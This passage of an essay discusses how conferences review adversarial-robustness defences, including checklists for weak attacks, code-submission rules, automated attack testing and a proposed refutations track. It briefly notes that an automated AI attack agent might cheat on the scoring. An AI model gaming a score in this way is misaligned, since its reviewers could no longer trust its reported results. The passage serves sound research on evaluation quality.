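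Submissions have also grown faster than the number of people who know the field. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions that year, about a tenfold increase in less than a decade. They doubt that better reviewing can solve the problem, because reviewers have little reason to do more than the minimum. The best reviewers may receive free registration, and conferences can reject the papers of people who write poor reviews, but rarely do.

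Some reviewers now have language models write their reviews. For its 2026 conference, ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs when both classified a review as entirely machine-written. A machine-written review may well include a routine request for an adaptive attack, but somebody has to study the defence to judge whether the authors' attack was any good.

Chance also plays a large part in which papers are accepted. In 2021 NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%, so they did better than chance, but not by much. If NeurIPS had run the process again, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. A similar NeurIPS experiment in 2014 had much the same result.

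These experiments covered papers on all subjects and every reason for rejection, so they don't measure how reliably reviewers notice weak attacks. Two committees might agree that a paper's figures are impossible but disagree about whether its idea is interesting. They might also both miss the same error, which would count as agreement.

Inconsistent decisions still matter for weak defences, because authors can try again elsewhere. Suppose each committee has a 70% chance of rejecting a defence with a poor evaluation. If the authors submit it to three conferences and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one accepts it is

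$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%.$$

USENIX Security and CCS don't let authors resubmit a rejected paper to the second round of the same year, but authors can send it to a different conference, where reviewers usually won't see the old reviews. ACL's shared reviewing system is an exception because it links a resubmission to the previous version, and one CachePrune reviewer commented on how the authors had responded to the earlier criticism.

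### Checks that need no new attack

A short checklist would help reviewers catch the simplest errors. They can answer each question below in a few minutes from the paper's figures or an extra test.

| Question | A paper it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Is accuracy higher under attack than without one? | Sabre |
| Is accuracy above the share of the largest class when every pixel can change by 0.5? | Sabre |
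| Does the attack still fail when it can replace nearly the whole image? | The 2023 IEEE S&P defence |
| Does a black-box attack do better than the white-box attack? | Thermometer encoding |
| Does the attack do better if it runs for longer? | Ensemble diversity |

This advice was already available when IEEE S&P accepted Sabre in 2024. Carlini and others had published the observation about grey images, and their 2019 guidelines were meant partly for reviewers. A checklist only helps if the conference makes somebody fill it in. An area chair could, for example, require written answers for any paper whose title or abstract claims robustness.

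The questions on the form matter too. If reviewers had been asked only whether a paper contained an adaptive attack, they would have flagged just three of the thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020, since the other ten papers had some analysis of one. In an essay on whether defences are improving, Carlini writes that researchers now at least try to attack their own defences, but still almost always do it incorrectly. If any adaptive attack is enough to satisfy the form, authors might be encouraged to run a weak one.

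No checklist would have caught every case. Reviewers would have needed to work through the formula for the attack's objective to find the mistake in the developers' test of asymmetrical adversarial training. The equivalent questions for language models are also less clear-cut. Nobody can calculate the highest possible accuracy against an attacker who may write any text, so reviewers have to ask how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attack used the paper's description of the defence.

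### Making reviewers run the code

Sabre's coding errors would have been hard to find from the paper alone. USENIX Security and CCS now expect authors to submit code with their papers, and let reviewers use it in judging them. CCS reviewers may reject a paper if they need the code to assess its main contribution and the authors left it out without good reason.

ACM CCS also forbids changes to the code after a deadline. If the paper and the code are later found not to match, the authors can't correct the paper and have to withdraw it. This rule would have helped with Sabre, whose developers added undocumented parts to the defence after others had attacked it, because attackers and reviewers would at least have known which version to test.

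Running a paper's code isn't enough to test its defence, however. Both conferences offer a separate check in which volunteers see whether an accepted paper's code works and reproduces the main results. Sabre's original code might well have passed, because somebody had to change the attack to find the mistake, and the unchanged code would have reproduced the same false accuracy figures.

CCS lets authors submit a small sample of material that is too big to host anonymously, such as a dataset of more than one gigabyte. A large language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. Authors can ask the conference to host files that they can't reduce. Otherwise, reviewers of a training-based defence might receive the training program but not the trained model, and would have to train the model themselves before they could attack it.

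### Attack tests during review

A conference could run its own attacks on every submitted defence. Automated attack tools are now cheap enough to make this realistic, at least for defences whose code runs with little preparation. A successful attack would be far more useful to the area chair than a reviewer's suspicion, and the authors could check it during the rebuttal.

Individual reviewers at CCS can't easily test a submitted defence with a commercial AI agent. The rules forbid them to give any part of a submission, including its code, to an outside AI service, because the service might store the material or train on it. The conference would need to run an agent on its own computers or have an agreement with an AI company that protects the authors' work. Authors can use such agents on their own defences before they submit.

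Conferences would also have to use the results carefully. An agent might attack a defence that it has set up wrongly, or cheat on the scoring, so a person would need to confirm any break. Authors whose defence survives might advertise the result as official approval, though it would only mean that one program had failed to break it. A conference could reduce that risk by telling reviewers only about successful attacks.

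Even an automated test may not fit into the review period for a large study or an expensive model. CCS has an advantage because its seven or eight weeks for minor revisions would leave time for a new attack. But reviewers may use that option only for small additions, and an adaptive attack that breaks the defence would change the paper's main conclusion.

### Publishing refutations

Conferences could make it easier to correct the record when reviewers miss a weak evaluation. Schaeffer and colleagues say the large machine-learning conferences have no editors who can remove a flawed paper after it is accepted, and no regular way to attach a correction. Critics therefore turn, as Carlini did with Sabre, to blogs and social media, where nobody referees the criticism and the authors can dismiss it. ICLR allows public comments, but few people see them.

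Schaeffer and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own referees and the same prestige as ordinary papers. Researchers whose paper is criticised would have a role in the review, and researchers could also submit criticism of their own earlier work. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a trial first.

One of their examples comes from the neighbouring field of privacy. A paper that won an award at ICML in 2022 claimed that training a model on a condensed version of a dataset protects the people in the original data. Carlini and others responded that the method was no more private than a naive alternative, and that one assumption in its proof was stronger than the conclusion. Another is a 2019 article that disputed a well-known explanation of adversarial examples and has received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

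Schaeffer and colleagues admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal and that each story probably has two sides. In one case, Schaeffer himself publicly alleged that an ICLR 2025 submission suppressed contrary evidence. The area chair rejected the submission, but somebody overruled the chair, and ICLR selected the paper for special attention. Readers hear only the critic's version, but the case does show that an area chair who is persuaded by a criticism can be overruled.

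The main conferences already publish papers that break defences, so this field may need a new track less than others do. Tramèr and colleagues published their study at NeurIPS in 2020, although the first reviews were mixed, partly because of concerns about how they had chosen the defences. One reviewer, a security researcher, thought the paper important because it showed "the low quality of adversarial ML defense publications that are accepted", according to the published reviews.

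But that study covered thirteen defences and offered general lessons. Reviewers who look for new ideas would be much less likely to accept a paper that breaks one defence by changing one line of code. Carlini called his own attack on Sabre "entirely uninteresting". CCS excludes collections of examples and "trial-and-error probes" from its scope, which might also discourage people from submitting simple breaks. A track for refutations would be most useful for these simple breaks, because they correct the record without teaching a new technique.

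USENIX already invites replication papers that "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results", as well as studies of why a result fails to replicate. A refutation of a single defence fits that description. But publishing one takes months, and by then other researchers may have compared their own work with the false result. Someone also has to want to do the work. Carlini has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks a newly accepted defence from one of the top security conferences before he does.

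Refutations need checking as much as defences do. Zloczower and colleagues, for example, withdrew their claim to have broken every defence mechanism. Letting the criticised authors take part would help to catch attacks on badly rebuilt versions of their defences. But they could also cause long delays by repeatedly changing a defence, so the track would need a rule fixing which version is under discussion.

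ICML accepted only research papers and position papers in 2026, so it had no separate track for refutations. A researcher with a one-line break of a defence had to submit it there as one of those two types of paper.
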